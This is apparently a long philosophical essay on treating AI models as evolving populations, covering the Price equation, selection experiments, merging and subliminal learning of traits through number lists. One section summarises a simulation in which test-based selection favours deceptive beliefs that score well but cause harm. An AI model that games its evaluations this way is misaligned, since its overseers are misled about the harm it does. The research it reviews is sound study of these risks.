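Lloyd adds an argument that she credits to Lewontin. To calculate the average fitness of A in the next generation, we need to know how often A will share a body with a. If mating is random, we can work this out from the gene frequencies, but we have to look at the genotypes to find out whether mating is random. So a model with only gene frequencies and gene fitnesses can't predict more than one step ahead unless we keep adding information about genotypes. Biologists call such a model dynamically insufficient.

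The writing service shows how much this can matter. Suppose the company copies existing pairs whole, in proportion to how many customers renew, instead of forming new random pairs. It starts with 6,400 pairs of Ms, 1,600 mixed pairs and 100 pairs of Ns, so N's share is 1/9. Pairs of Ms decline by 10 percent a month relative to mixed pairs. After 14 months the mixed pairs outnumber them, and N's share keeps rising toward one half. Under random pairing, it would have stayed at 1/9 indefinitely. The two versions differ only in how pairs form, since both begin with the same files in the same proportions and each kind of pair is as successful in one version as in the other.

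Lloyd thinks this rules out a purely gene-level account of selection. But Kerr and Godfrey-Smith point out that a description in terms of groups also needs a rule for how groups form. Even if we know how successful every kind of pair is, we can't predict N's share without knowing whether the company will reshuffle the pairs. Lloyd accepts that genotype models need information about genes, because genes separate and recombine in every generation. The argument is therefore a good one against relying on the shares of weight files alone, but it doesn't show that pairs alone would be enough. She concludes that an adequate account often has to combine several levels.

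### Selection theory as bookkeeping

Walsh (2004), in *Bookkeeping or metaphysics*, denies that natural selection causes populations to change. Most people in this debate assume that it does, and disagree about where it acts. Walsh regards selection theory itself as "a fancy kind of 'bookkeeping'", which explains change by the statistical structure of a population and not by the causes of survival and reproduction. On this view, there is no real question about which units selection acts on.

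Similarly, suppose young drivers make more claims than older ones, and their share of an insurance company's customers doubles. The company can explain why total claims have gone up without knowing what caused any of the accidents.

If Walsh is right that every account of selection is bookkeeping, including population-level accounts of AI, then weight-level accounts can't be faulted for it. Suppose two checkpoints have 100 customers each, and 90 of the first checkpoint's customers renew but only 60 of the second's do. The first checkpoint's share of customers rises from 50 to 60 percent. We can calculate this without considering weights, but the calculation doesn't explain why customers renewed. A critic who expects defenders of weight-level accounts to supply causes has to supply them for checkpoints and deployments too.

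Some records would still be better than others. The writing company can predict N's share in a year's time if it has a record of pairs and a rule for how they form, but not if it has only the shares of M and N. This is true whether or not selection is a cause, so even someone who accepts Walsh's view has a reason to want more than a count of weight files.

### False, or true but uninformative

People who dismiss weight-level accounts as bookkeeping could mean that the accounts are false, or that they are true but tell us nothing new. Only careless versions are false, such as the claim that selection has stopped when N's share stays at 1/9, or the claim that N is simply a worse file than M. It is true that N does better than M when paired with an M and worse when paired with an N. The translation between members and groups makes this statement about weight files exactly as accurate as the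 corresponding statement about pairs.

The charge that weight-level accounts are uninformative is harder to answer. Once the company knows how well each pair does, how its copies are divided between M and N, and how new pairs form, it can't predict anything more by restating this in terms of weight files. Lloyd's argument supports this charge better than the charge of falsehood, since a description can add nothing to another and still be true. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith offer a partial defense, because the file-level numbers made it easy to see that M and N would coexist, although someone with enough patience could have worked that out from the pairs.

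A defender can also stop claiming that selection acts on weights. Williams did something similar with genes. Lloyd notes that he wrote in 1992 that selection always acts on interactors, but kept calling the replicator the unit of selection because it is what benefits in the long run. The equivalent position for AI is that customers choose among deployments, or pairs of them, and weight files carry the results into the next round. The bookkeeping objection doesn't count against this position, which is about inheritance rather than the causes of success. But this position applies only where developers build the next model from existing weights, which they don't do in distillation or retraining from scratch.

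## Describing AI evolution as change in a population of checkpoints and deployments

Researchers can describe AI evolution at the population level without making any claim about replicators. They pick a population, such as all the checkpoints a company maintains or all the deployments in a market, and measure a trait in each member, such as how often it cites a source. They measure success as the number of descendants a member leaves or its share of use, and heredity as the resemblance between parents and descendants. Lo and Zhao set up their comparison with biology this way, treating modified models or agents as offspring and developers' evaluation and retention of candidates as differential reproductive success.

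### The Price equation

The main mathematical tool for this kind of account is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes gene frequencies. Bourrat's version includes heritability, but the more general form doesn't and follows from the definition of an average.

Suppose each member of a population has a trait value z and leaves w descendants, whose average trait value is z + Δz. Write E for an average over the parents, and w̄ and z̄ for the averages of w and z. Each parent counts in the next generation as many times as it has descendants, so the new average is:

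z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄ = E(wz) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Subtracting the old average gives the change:

Δz̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. So:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the change due to transmission, which is the average difference between parents and their descendants, with more successful parents counting for more. The derivation does not assume copying, so a descendant can come from fine-tuning, distillation or retraining, as long as someone can identify what it descended from.

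Suppose three checkpoints cite sources in 20, 40 and 60 percent of their answers. Users like citations, so the company builds more new models from the checkpoints that cite more, but each retraining lowers the citation rate by 10 percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Trait (z) | Descendants (w) | Trait of each descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 |

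The averages are z̄ = 0.4 and w̄ = 2, and E(wz) is (0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8) / 3 = 0.933. The two terms are:

Selection: (0.933 − 0.8) / 2 = +0.067

Transmission: (2 × −0.1) / 2 = −0.1

The average therefore falls from 0.400 to 0.367, even though selection favors citing sources. A manager who saw only the averages might conclude that users had come to dislike citations, when in fact the retraining caused the drop.

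If the company had copied the checkpoints exactly, Δz would have been zero and the average would have risen to 0.467. Exact copying is therefore a special case in which the transmission term is zero. The term is also zero when copying errors cancel out.

The size of the selection term depends on which version of the equation one uses, although the total change is the same. For the earlier parents of sizes 0.75 and 1, the general form gives +0.0179 for selection and −0.0143 for transmission. Bourrat's version multiplies the covariance by heritability, so the whole rise of 0.0036 counts as selection.

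The equation also holds for any set of numbers, whatever caused them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it as an "accounting mechanism" for traits that change during training even though the reward doesn't target them. The bookkeeping objection therefore applies to this account too. Anyone who uses the account needs experiments to find out why some members of the population do better than others.

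### Twenty deployments with the same weights

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up such an experiment with twenty deployments of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all of them tried the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, its replacement got a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model reworded the prompt without any information about what the market rewarded.

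One market fined a deployment 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged one unit per output token (a word or part of a word), so a deployment that used 309 tokens per answer went bankrupt in the fifth round. In a neutral condition without money, the researchers removed two deployments at random each round and chose parents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens used, first and last round |
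|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The neutral condition gives a rough estimate of transmission. Without any selection, accuracy still rose by 29 points, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate. That rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't rule out such a bias. Without the neutral condition, readers might easily have credited selection with all 57 points of the rise in the first market.

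In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though nobody paid for wrong answers. Deployments that write out their working get more answers right but use more tokens, so selecting for lower token use also selected for lower accuracy. Some of the surviving prompts described the model as "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

Every deployment ran on the same weights throughout, so a count of weight files would show no change. Every prompt changed when it passed to a new deployment, which counts against treating the prompts as replicators. The researchers designed the experiment to meet Lewontin's conditions, so it shows that deployments can evolve this way but not how often they do in real markets.

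### Whole models and their recipes

Dalla Riva gives the fullest population-level account of language models. In this account, the evolving entities are whole trained models and the lineages they form. A single training run counts as development, like an animal's growth, so the weight updates within it aren't steps in evolution. Descent includes distillation and retraining as well as copying and fine-tuning. Selection acts on a model's set of distinctions, meaning which states of the world lead it to make different predictions.

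On this account, models form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, which can be weights, architecture, a training recipe or data.
2. Inherited modifications make lineages differ in the distinctions they draw.
3. The better a model does in deployment, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it, fine-tune it, distill it or train further models from it.
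4. Success depends on how the whole model performs across its tasks.

Weights are only one item in the first condition, and a lineage can meet that condition without them. None of the conditions requires a copy, although Dalla Riva once calls whole models "the replicating entities".

Predicting how the population will change requires stronger assumptions. A model's fitness must not depend on which rivals are around, people must choose parent models in proportion to their fitness, and the next generation must depend only on the present one. Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market. That seems right, since a coding model's success depends on what else programmers can buy. Rapid changes in what users want are a more serious problem for the theory than deliberate engineering and borrowing between companies, because those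 can speed up a population's progress without changing what it is moving toward.

Dalla Riva also ran a selection experiment on very small language models trained on source code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The heritable trait was part of the training recipe: the fraction of the code that kept its brackets. A model's fitness depended on whether it predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with the brackets shuffled, although nothing in its training text labeled code as correct or incorrect.

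Models that had never seen brackets scored effectively zero (−0.002) on this test. Those trained with a tenth of the bracketed code scored 0.46, and those trained with all of it scored 0.78. Over 25 generations of selection, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89. In a second task, where the training text did include labels, the corresponding trait rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

In nearly every generation of the first task, the trait's average among the selected parents was at least as high as in the whole population. The difference between those two averages is the selection term, Cov(w, z) / w̄. The direction of the change is expected, since a model can hardly learn about brackets without seeing any. But the experiment shows selection acting on a trait of the recipe, which is useful for describing companies that retrain their models from scratch. A defender of replicators could answer that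 the recipe is the replicator, provided it is passed on largely intact.

### Selection on beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* represents each model as a set of beliefs and leaves out weights. Each belief has one score for how good it makes the model look on a test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit their beliefs, either unchanged or with some replaced at random.

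If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25 percent when the scores are unrelated and about 17 percent when their correlation, ρ, is 0.5. In the simplest simulation, an average of 35 percent of beliefs were deceptive after selection with unrelated scores. Selection removes beliefs that look bad and leaves those that look good, including harmful ones. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained.

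Exact inheritance also limited selection to the sets of beliefs present at the start. In a later version with strong selection, average test scores reached 0.70 under exact inheritance and 0.96 with mutation. The higher scores didn't make the models more beneficial. With mutation, their average true value was slightly negative under weak selection and a little worse under strong selection.

Better detection of harmful beliefs reduced their share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining better detection with mutation and with tests that adapted to common deceptive beliefs reduced the share by 8.7 points without significantly lowering scores.

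These results depend on assumptions about beliefs, including that they act independently and that their effects add up, and the simulation contains no real language models. It does show that researchers can study selection among models without representing their weights. But most beliefs in the simulation pass intact from parent to offspring, which makes them good replicators, so it doesn't show that replicators are unnecessary.

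### What the Hugging Face record shows about resemblance

Laufer and colleagues found a family resemblance in the descriptions of models on Hugging Face, and also measured how often particular traits change between parent and child. The license differed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the listed task differed in 23 percent of the pairs they could compare. The researchers could arrange the twenty most common licenses in an order, broadly from restrictive to permissive, that 84 percent of the license changes followed.

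Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressure from the market or from developers' habits. In the Price equation, any difference between a parent and its child belongs to transmission. Selection for English-only models would mean that they had more children than other models, and comparing parents with their children wouldn't show that. Demand may still drive the trend if developers drop other languages because they expect users to want only English, but it would then affect how developers alter models rather than which models have descendants.

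Licenses and language tags are poor guides to what a model can do. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, examined the performance of 2,934 Hugging Face models on six benchmarks. One of their methods predicted a model's answers by averaging the results of close relatives, such as its parent. Across models of many kinds, the predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with actual performance. The correlation was only 0.26 for a more elaborate method that used a model's architecture, size and type, but not its family tree. So related models resemble each other in ability, and knowing a model's parent provides information about its performance that its size and architecture don't.

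Some abilities may be more heritable than others. Among models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, averaging over relatives predicted complex reasoning well (a correlation of 0.61) and instruction-following badly (0.18). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than reasoning. This is plausible, but the test set had only 18 models. In the larger and more varied collection, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.38 and 0.37.

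Neither study can distinguish between the weight-centered view and a population-level account. The family trees record relationships such as fine-tuning and merging, which start from existing weights, so both views predict that parent and child models will resemble each other. The trees mostly leave out cases where the two views make different predictions. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen 1.5 as unrelated because each is a base model, even though the same developer released both under the same name. Experiments in which no weights pass from parent to child provide better evidence. In one such test in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a child trained partly on its parent's text predicted the same next token as the parent for 71 percent of the tokens in the parent's samples.

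### Counting members and measuring success

Whether a population of AI models has evolved depends on whether we count checkpoints or deployments as its members. Suppose checkpoint X cites sources in 20 percent of its answers and has one deployment, while checkpoint Y cites them in 60 percent and has nine. The average is 40 percent over checkpoints and 56 percent over deployments. If the company then adds ten more deployments of X, the average over deployments falls to 38 percent, but the average over checkpoints doesn't change.

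Descendants are hard to count too. A merged model has at least two parents, so we might give each parent half a descendant. The Price equation allows fractions, but we have to choose them, and for a student distilled from fifty teachers any choice will be fairly arbitrary. The number of children also depends on whether we count quantizations, which make up most of the children of IBM's Granite model.

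The most used model can also differ from the one with the most descendants. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Dalla Riva's comparison with biology uses a third measure of fitness, benchmark performance. A model can do well on benchmarks and still have few users and no descendants.

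The members of the population can also be users rather than models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who tend to copy more successful users' choice of model and the general instructions they give it. The model is then a trait of the user, and it spreads when more users adopt it. This seems a sensible way to study market share, but its results aren't directly comparable with those from a family tree of checkpoints.

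The account can still be useful, since biologists also have to decide whether to count a strawberry plant and its runners as one individual or several. But a claim that a trait is spreading among AI models means little until we know which models are in the population and what counts as success.

### Developers as breeders

People choose which models to develop further, usually with a purpose in mind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls this domesticated evolution when humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. An article on Human Progress applies the same test to animals and classes house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them roam freely. Models that anyone can download and fine-tune may be a similar intermediate case, since the original developer can't control who makes descendants from them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher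 Simon Friederich agree with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they came to reproduce without human supervision and compete in a truly Darwinian way.

In the Price equation, a dog breeder's choices and a predator's both affect w. The difference between breeding and blind competition matters only for predicting which traits will spread. Developers' choices are harder to classify because they can fall under either term of the equation. A company that wants more citations could build its next model from the checkpoint that cites most, which is selection, or train its current model to cite more, which is transmission.

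Many real cases combine selection and transmission. Suppose a company starts with a model that cites sources in 40 percent of its answers and trains ten candidate successors. The candidates also average 40 percent, and the company releases only the best, which reaches 55 percent. The whole 15-point rise counts as selection if the population includes all ten candidates, but as transmission if it includes only released models, because one parent then has one descendant. Outsiders usually see only the released models, so they will tend to record as transmission what the company's engineers would call selection.

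## Experiments on inheritance through weights and through outputs

The family trees of models mix together several possible causes of resemblance. Experimenters can separate these causes by training two copies of the same weights on different data, or by passing on only a parent's answers. Most experiments so far use small models and simple traits, but they address both disputed questions: which differences between parents reappear in their offspring, and whether selection can build on those differences.

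### Evolving models with and without copied weights

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce.

| What the offspring inherits | Where new variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the weights | Nowhere | Copies well but cannot evolve |
| A text from which training rebuilds the weights | Errors in writing out the text | Selection improves the copying |
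| The weights, with random changes | Mutations during copying | Populations die out, stall or stop mutating |
| Samples of the parent's output | Sampling errors | The child learns part of what its parent knows |
| A copy of the weights, and a body of text for fine-tuning it | Changes to that text | Not tested |

The models that inherited a text were tiny, with about 27,000 weights at the start. Each of the 100 models in a population had the same amount of computation to divide between its own training and producing offspring. Models that needed less computation to train and copied their text accurately therefore left more working descendants. At first only 5.5 percent of offspring had an exact copy of their parent's text, but after 16 generations 92 percent did. All 88 working models in the last generation had the same two mutations. One widened the network, and the other made it learn in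 larger steps.

Offspring had no access to their parents' weight files, so selection worked here without copied weights. It still involved a replicator, because the inherited text is one by Dawkins's standard. Selection improved only the copying in this experiment, but Hintze also selected a single lineage for its skill at a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The strategy took up one line of the inherited text, and within 107 steps it improved from handling 47.5 percent of trials correctly to handling all of them. Material that was not under selection decayed. In another lineage, 26 of the 100 facts in the text had mutated after 300 steps, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions about them.

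The models that inherited mutated weights did much worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and again selected for success at the block game. The first models got 50 percent of trials right, and the surviving ones averaged 57 to 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve others stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the step that makes mutations. Models with this defect took over because their offspring had no harmful new mutations. When Hintze gave unchanged copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

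This result counts less against the weight-centered view than it appears to, because it came from an unusual feature of the setup. The weights had to produce the instructions for copying themselves, so a random change was more likely to damage the copying than to improve the play. Commercial model weights don't have to produce such instructions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching directly over the weights of models with billions of parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that in this method a program makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them all, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. Changes to the weights can't break the program that copies them, so selection among variant weights can work. However, the next set of weights combines information from many copies and need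 not match any of them.

Commercial practice also differs from Hintze's populations in that companies don't wait for random mutations. They copy a working file, fine-tune the copy toward a goal, and test it before release. This process is close to the one method Hintze did not try. Hintze would call such a lineage Lamarckian rather than Darwinian, but it could still meet Lewontin's conditions.

### Copying and then fine-tuning

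Gilestro ran an experiment close to that untested case. Three lineages shared a base model whose 1.5 billion weights stayed fixed. In each of six generations, Gilestro gave the child a copy of its parent's adapter and trained the copy on a new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The training also included 150 examples of the skills the lineage already had. Lineages that never merged with others averaged about 80 percent accuracy across the six skills, and their accuracy on the first skill they learned rose from 85 to 88 percent.

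Copied weights can therefore accumulate skills over several generations, though the practice examples account for some of the improvement. Selection added almost nothing. When Gilestro replaced the worst lineage in each generation with a copy of the best, final accuracy was 80.4 percent, compared with 79.6 percent without selection. Selection had few lasting differences to act on because every lineage eventually learned every skill. A fairer test would let lineages learn different things and then compete.

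In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of copied weights from those of fine-tuning data by swapping the data between models. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with example responses, three times per combination. They then tested the twelve resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it.

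Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a grouping fits. Grouping by base scored 0.104, and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a good deal, but in this comparison only the score for grouping by base was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in models that other people had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

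The fine-tuned models mostly kept the biases of their base model, whereas the young fire ant queens grew to suit the colony that raised them. This suggests that the differences in bias came from the copied weights rather than the fine-tuning data. It doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the pretraining data that produced them, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining text. To do that, researchers would have to retrain each base model with a new random seed and see whether the same biases came back.

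### Learning only from a parent's output

To test a real language model, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, as the parent. The child had the same architecture but started from random weights. It trained on text the parent had written, learning at each token to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token. After about 2 billion tokens, it had recovered a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent on a test and the parent scores 55, a child that recovers a third of the margin scores 35.

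The losses followed a pattern. The child kept more of the facts that its parent was most confident about, and agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41 of the margin, which would mean that more training could never close the gap, but a straight line fits the results equally well. The child was also trained on less than a ten-thousandth as many tokens as the original, which was trained on 36 trillion. So the experiment shows that a small training budget produces a poor copy, but not how good a copy a large company could make.

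Gilestro uses the Wright–Fisher process, population genetics' standard description of random drift in a finite population, to describe what happens when each generation of models learns from the last. A model's knowledge is represented as a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. A child model learns from n items drawn at random from its parent's output, and its probabilities are the frequencies of the items in that sample. Rare items disappear by chance, and nothing in the process brings them back.

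Diversity, H, is the probability that two items drawn at random are different:

H = 1 − Σp²

On average, each generation loses 1/n of its diversity. With 200 samples per generation, about 61 percent is left after 100 generations.

Adding verified real data stops the decline. Suppose each generation learns from m real samples as well as n inherited ones, where m is much smaller than n, and let H* be the diversity of the real data. Drift removes about H/n in each generation. The real samples restore about 2(m/n)(H* − H), where the 2 is there because either item in a pair can be a real one. Diversity settles where the loss equals the gain:

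H/n = 2(m/n)(H* − H)

H = H* × 2m / (2m + 1)

The size of the inherited sample, n, cancels out. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve about 95 percent, whether the child also learns from 200 inherited samples or 2 million.

This result describes overall diversity and is a poor guide to whether any particular rare skill survives. If a skill appears in one real sample in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63 percent chance of including it. Trained networks also follow the formula only roughly. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generation on the previous one's images. Within fifteen generations, the number of kinds of digit fell from thirty to one. Preventing this took about 10 percent real data, twice as much as the simple model needed.

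Real data also weaken heredity, because they pull every lineage toward the same source. In the simple model, if two lineages each learn from 200 inherited samples and 10 real ones, the expected difference between them shrinks by about 5 percent per generation and halves in about 14. With 2 million inherited samples, the same 10 real ones barely reduce the difference. Inheritance through output can therefore preserve differences long enough for selection to act on them, but only where most of a model's training text comes from its own parent.

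### Averaging answers and merging weights

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring are an average of their parents, every cross dilutes a rare useful trait. Gilestro argues that the same dilution happens when a child model learns from the average of several parents' outputs. Suppose only one of five parents uses an unusual proof technique, and only in 1 percent of its answers. If the child learns equally from all five, the technique appears in 0.2 percent of its training text. If the child learns from one parent chosen at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the technique appears in 1 percent of the text, and otherwise it never appears. The expected share is 0.2 percent in both cases, and for very rare skills the chance that the technique appears at all is also the same. Having five parents helps only if the child can learn each skill from the parent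 that is best at it.

Gilestro trained three adapters for the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merged their weights. On easy tasks, the merged model scored 65 percent and the best specialist 59 percent with a small base model. With a larger one, they scored 87 and 81 percent. On hard tasks, a plain average of the weights only matched the best specialist, at 41 percent. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the one trained for it scored 50 percent.

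Repeated merging greatly reduced accuracy. In the six-generation experiment, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every time fell to 27 percent, while those that never merged reached 80 percent. Lineages that merged with an ancestor from three generations back reached 66 percent.

These results show that one model can inherit separate skills through its parents' weights, with no training text passing between the parents. But they don't show that weights carry skills better than outputs do, because Gilestro did not train a comparable language model on the same specialists' answers. Averaging weights also causes dilution, since a change made in only one of three parents enters the average at a third of its size. The method that did best on hard tasks keeps the specialists unchanged and produces no offspring.

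Comparing parents' weights was also a poor way to tell whether they could merge. For 39 pairs of specialists, Gilestro measured how far the merged model fell short of what its parents could do between them. The shortfall correlated at 0.45 with how often the parents answered the same questions differently, and had no detectable correlation with the distance between their weight changes. In a test with small image classifiers, two networks trained on the same task from different random starts merged almost perfectly after a program matched up their internal units.

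Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is a convention, a way of answering a class of questions, such as replying "yes" or "no" rather than "1" or "2". The evidence is modest, since a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained and the differences between the predictors weren't statistically significant. But if the conclusion is right, very different sets of weights can hold the same inherited unit, which makes it hard to treat the weight file itself as the replicator.

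### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a teacher model with a preference for some animal, such as owls, continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal when asked for its own. This worked when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, and mostly failed otherwise.

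Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the base matters. A simplified version starts with the base model's weights, θ, and the small change, Δ, that turned the base into the teacher. For any input, let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights alter the output. The teacher's output then differs from the base's by about JΔ. A student that starts from θ takes a small training step to reduce this gap, and if training minimizes the squared error, the step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To find out whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

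Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student need to share for subliminal learning to occur. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers trained several versions from different random starting weights or with the training data in a different order. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students named the target animal with higher probability than any control did, and how far those students exceeded their own matched controls.

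| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained base | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even an architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared weights are therefore unnecessary, but they make a large difference when the student receives only numbers from the teacher. Which weights matter is less clear. Among OLMo models, pairs with the same trained base again did best, with a median rise of 9.6 points. But pairs that shared only their random starting weights did no better than pairs that shared neither those weights nor training data.

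Sharing a base model did not consistently help transfer when students learned from more than numbers. In a second design, the student continued ordinary passages of text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Preferences then passed even between models with different bases. Much of the signal came from the higher probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, even though the researchers had screened those names out of the text.

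Transfer through numbers is strongest when the student already has nearly all of the teacher's weights, which is a fair point in favor of the weight-centered view. But those weights don't explain which preference a student acquires. If one copy of a base model learns from the numbers of a teacher that prefers owls, and another copy learns from the numbers of a teacher that prefers cats, the students will tend to differ, although they began with identical weights. Haig's rule assigns whatever two alternatives share to the environment, so the inherited difference is in the numbers and the base model is part of the environment. If two different base models learn from the same owl-preferring teacher's numbers, the roles reverse, and the base model makes the difference to whether the student comes to prefer owls.

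Subliminal learning may also be too fragile to matter much outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the student's adapter, which sets how many extra weights it has. When the trait was a preference for wolves, the student named a wolf in 9 percent of answers at rank 4, about the same as before training. The figure rose to 50 percent at rank 32 but was only 22 percent at rank 256. The rank 32 figure dropped to 13 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt the student had trained with. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model. The copying is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express related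 traits as well as the teacher's own.

### What lasts over many generations

Selection can only build on differences that last across generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on numbers written by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The unmodified base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

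After the first step, the decline slowed to about 14 percent per generation, and later to about 7 percent. In the Price equation, this loss is part of the transmission term. By Williams's test, people would have to favor models that prefer owls by several times 7 percent per generation for the preference to count as an evolutionary gene. Vo and colleagues followed only three lineages, and chose two of them because most of the teacher's answers passed the filter. Other lineages might therefore lose the trait faster.

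Eight teachers were trained identically except for the random seed, and all of them mentioned owls in every answer to the animal questions. But when they had to continue lists of numbers, the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some teachers wrote words instead of numbers. Parents that answered the animal questions alike could therefore pass on very different amounts of training data.

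A model can also inherit a trait that doesn't show in its behavior. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the original teachers' direction. Anyone who measured only its answers under that condition would have concluded that the trait was gone.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two routes directly. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When each new model started from the original weights and was trained only to imitate those outputs, the trait usually stayed level or faded. When it grew stronger, the result was hard to reproduce. One run made a model more superstitious, but none of ten repeats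 did, even though only the later random seeds were changed.

The researchers then switched to preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another. Each generation learned to favor the previous generation's answers over the original model's. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew steadily stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation also started from the previous generation's weights. If it started from the original weights instead, most traits didn't grow this way, and the one exception stopped growing after the second round.

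This is good evidence that carrying weights forward can matter, at least for small models and the few traits that Roe and colleagues tried with this method. It isn't evidence of selection among weight files, because each lineage had only one model per generation, with no competitors. The trait grew because each round of training started from the previous round's weights and pushed them further in the same direction.

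## What the replicator description adds, case by case

Two descriptions of the same events can both be true, and one can still be more useful than the other. Calling weight files replicators adds something to a population-level account if it passes at least one of three tests:

- Prediction: it leads us to expect a different outcome.
- Explanation: it accounts for a regularity that the population-level account has to take as given.
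- Intervention: it points to a different action that works.

To compare the two descriptions fairly, we must allow both the same facts. A population-level account must already include how each model descends from its parent, so it can include the fact that one checkpoint is an exact copy of another. We can then ask whether anything changes when we add that the copy is a replicator and that selection among models is competition among such files.

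### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organizations can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific work, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

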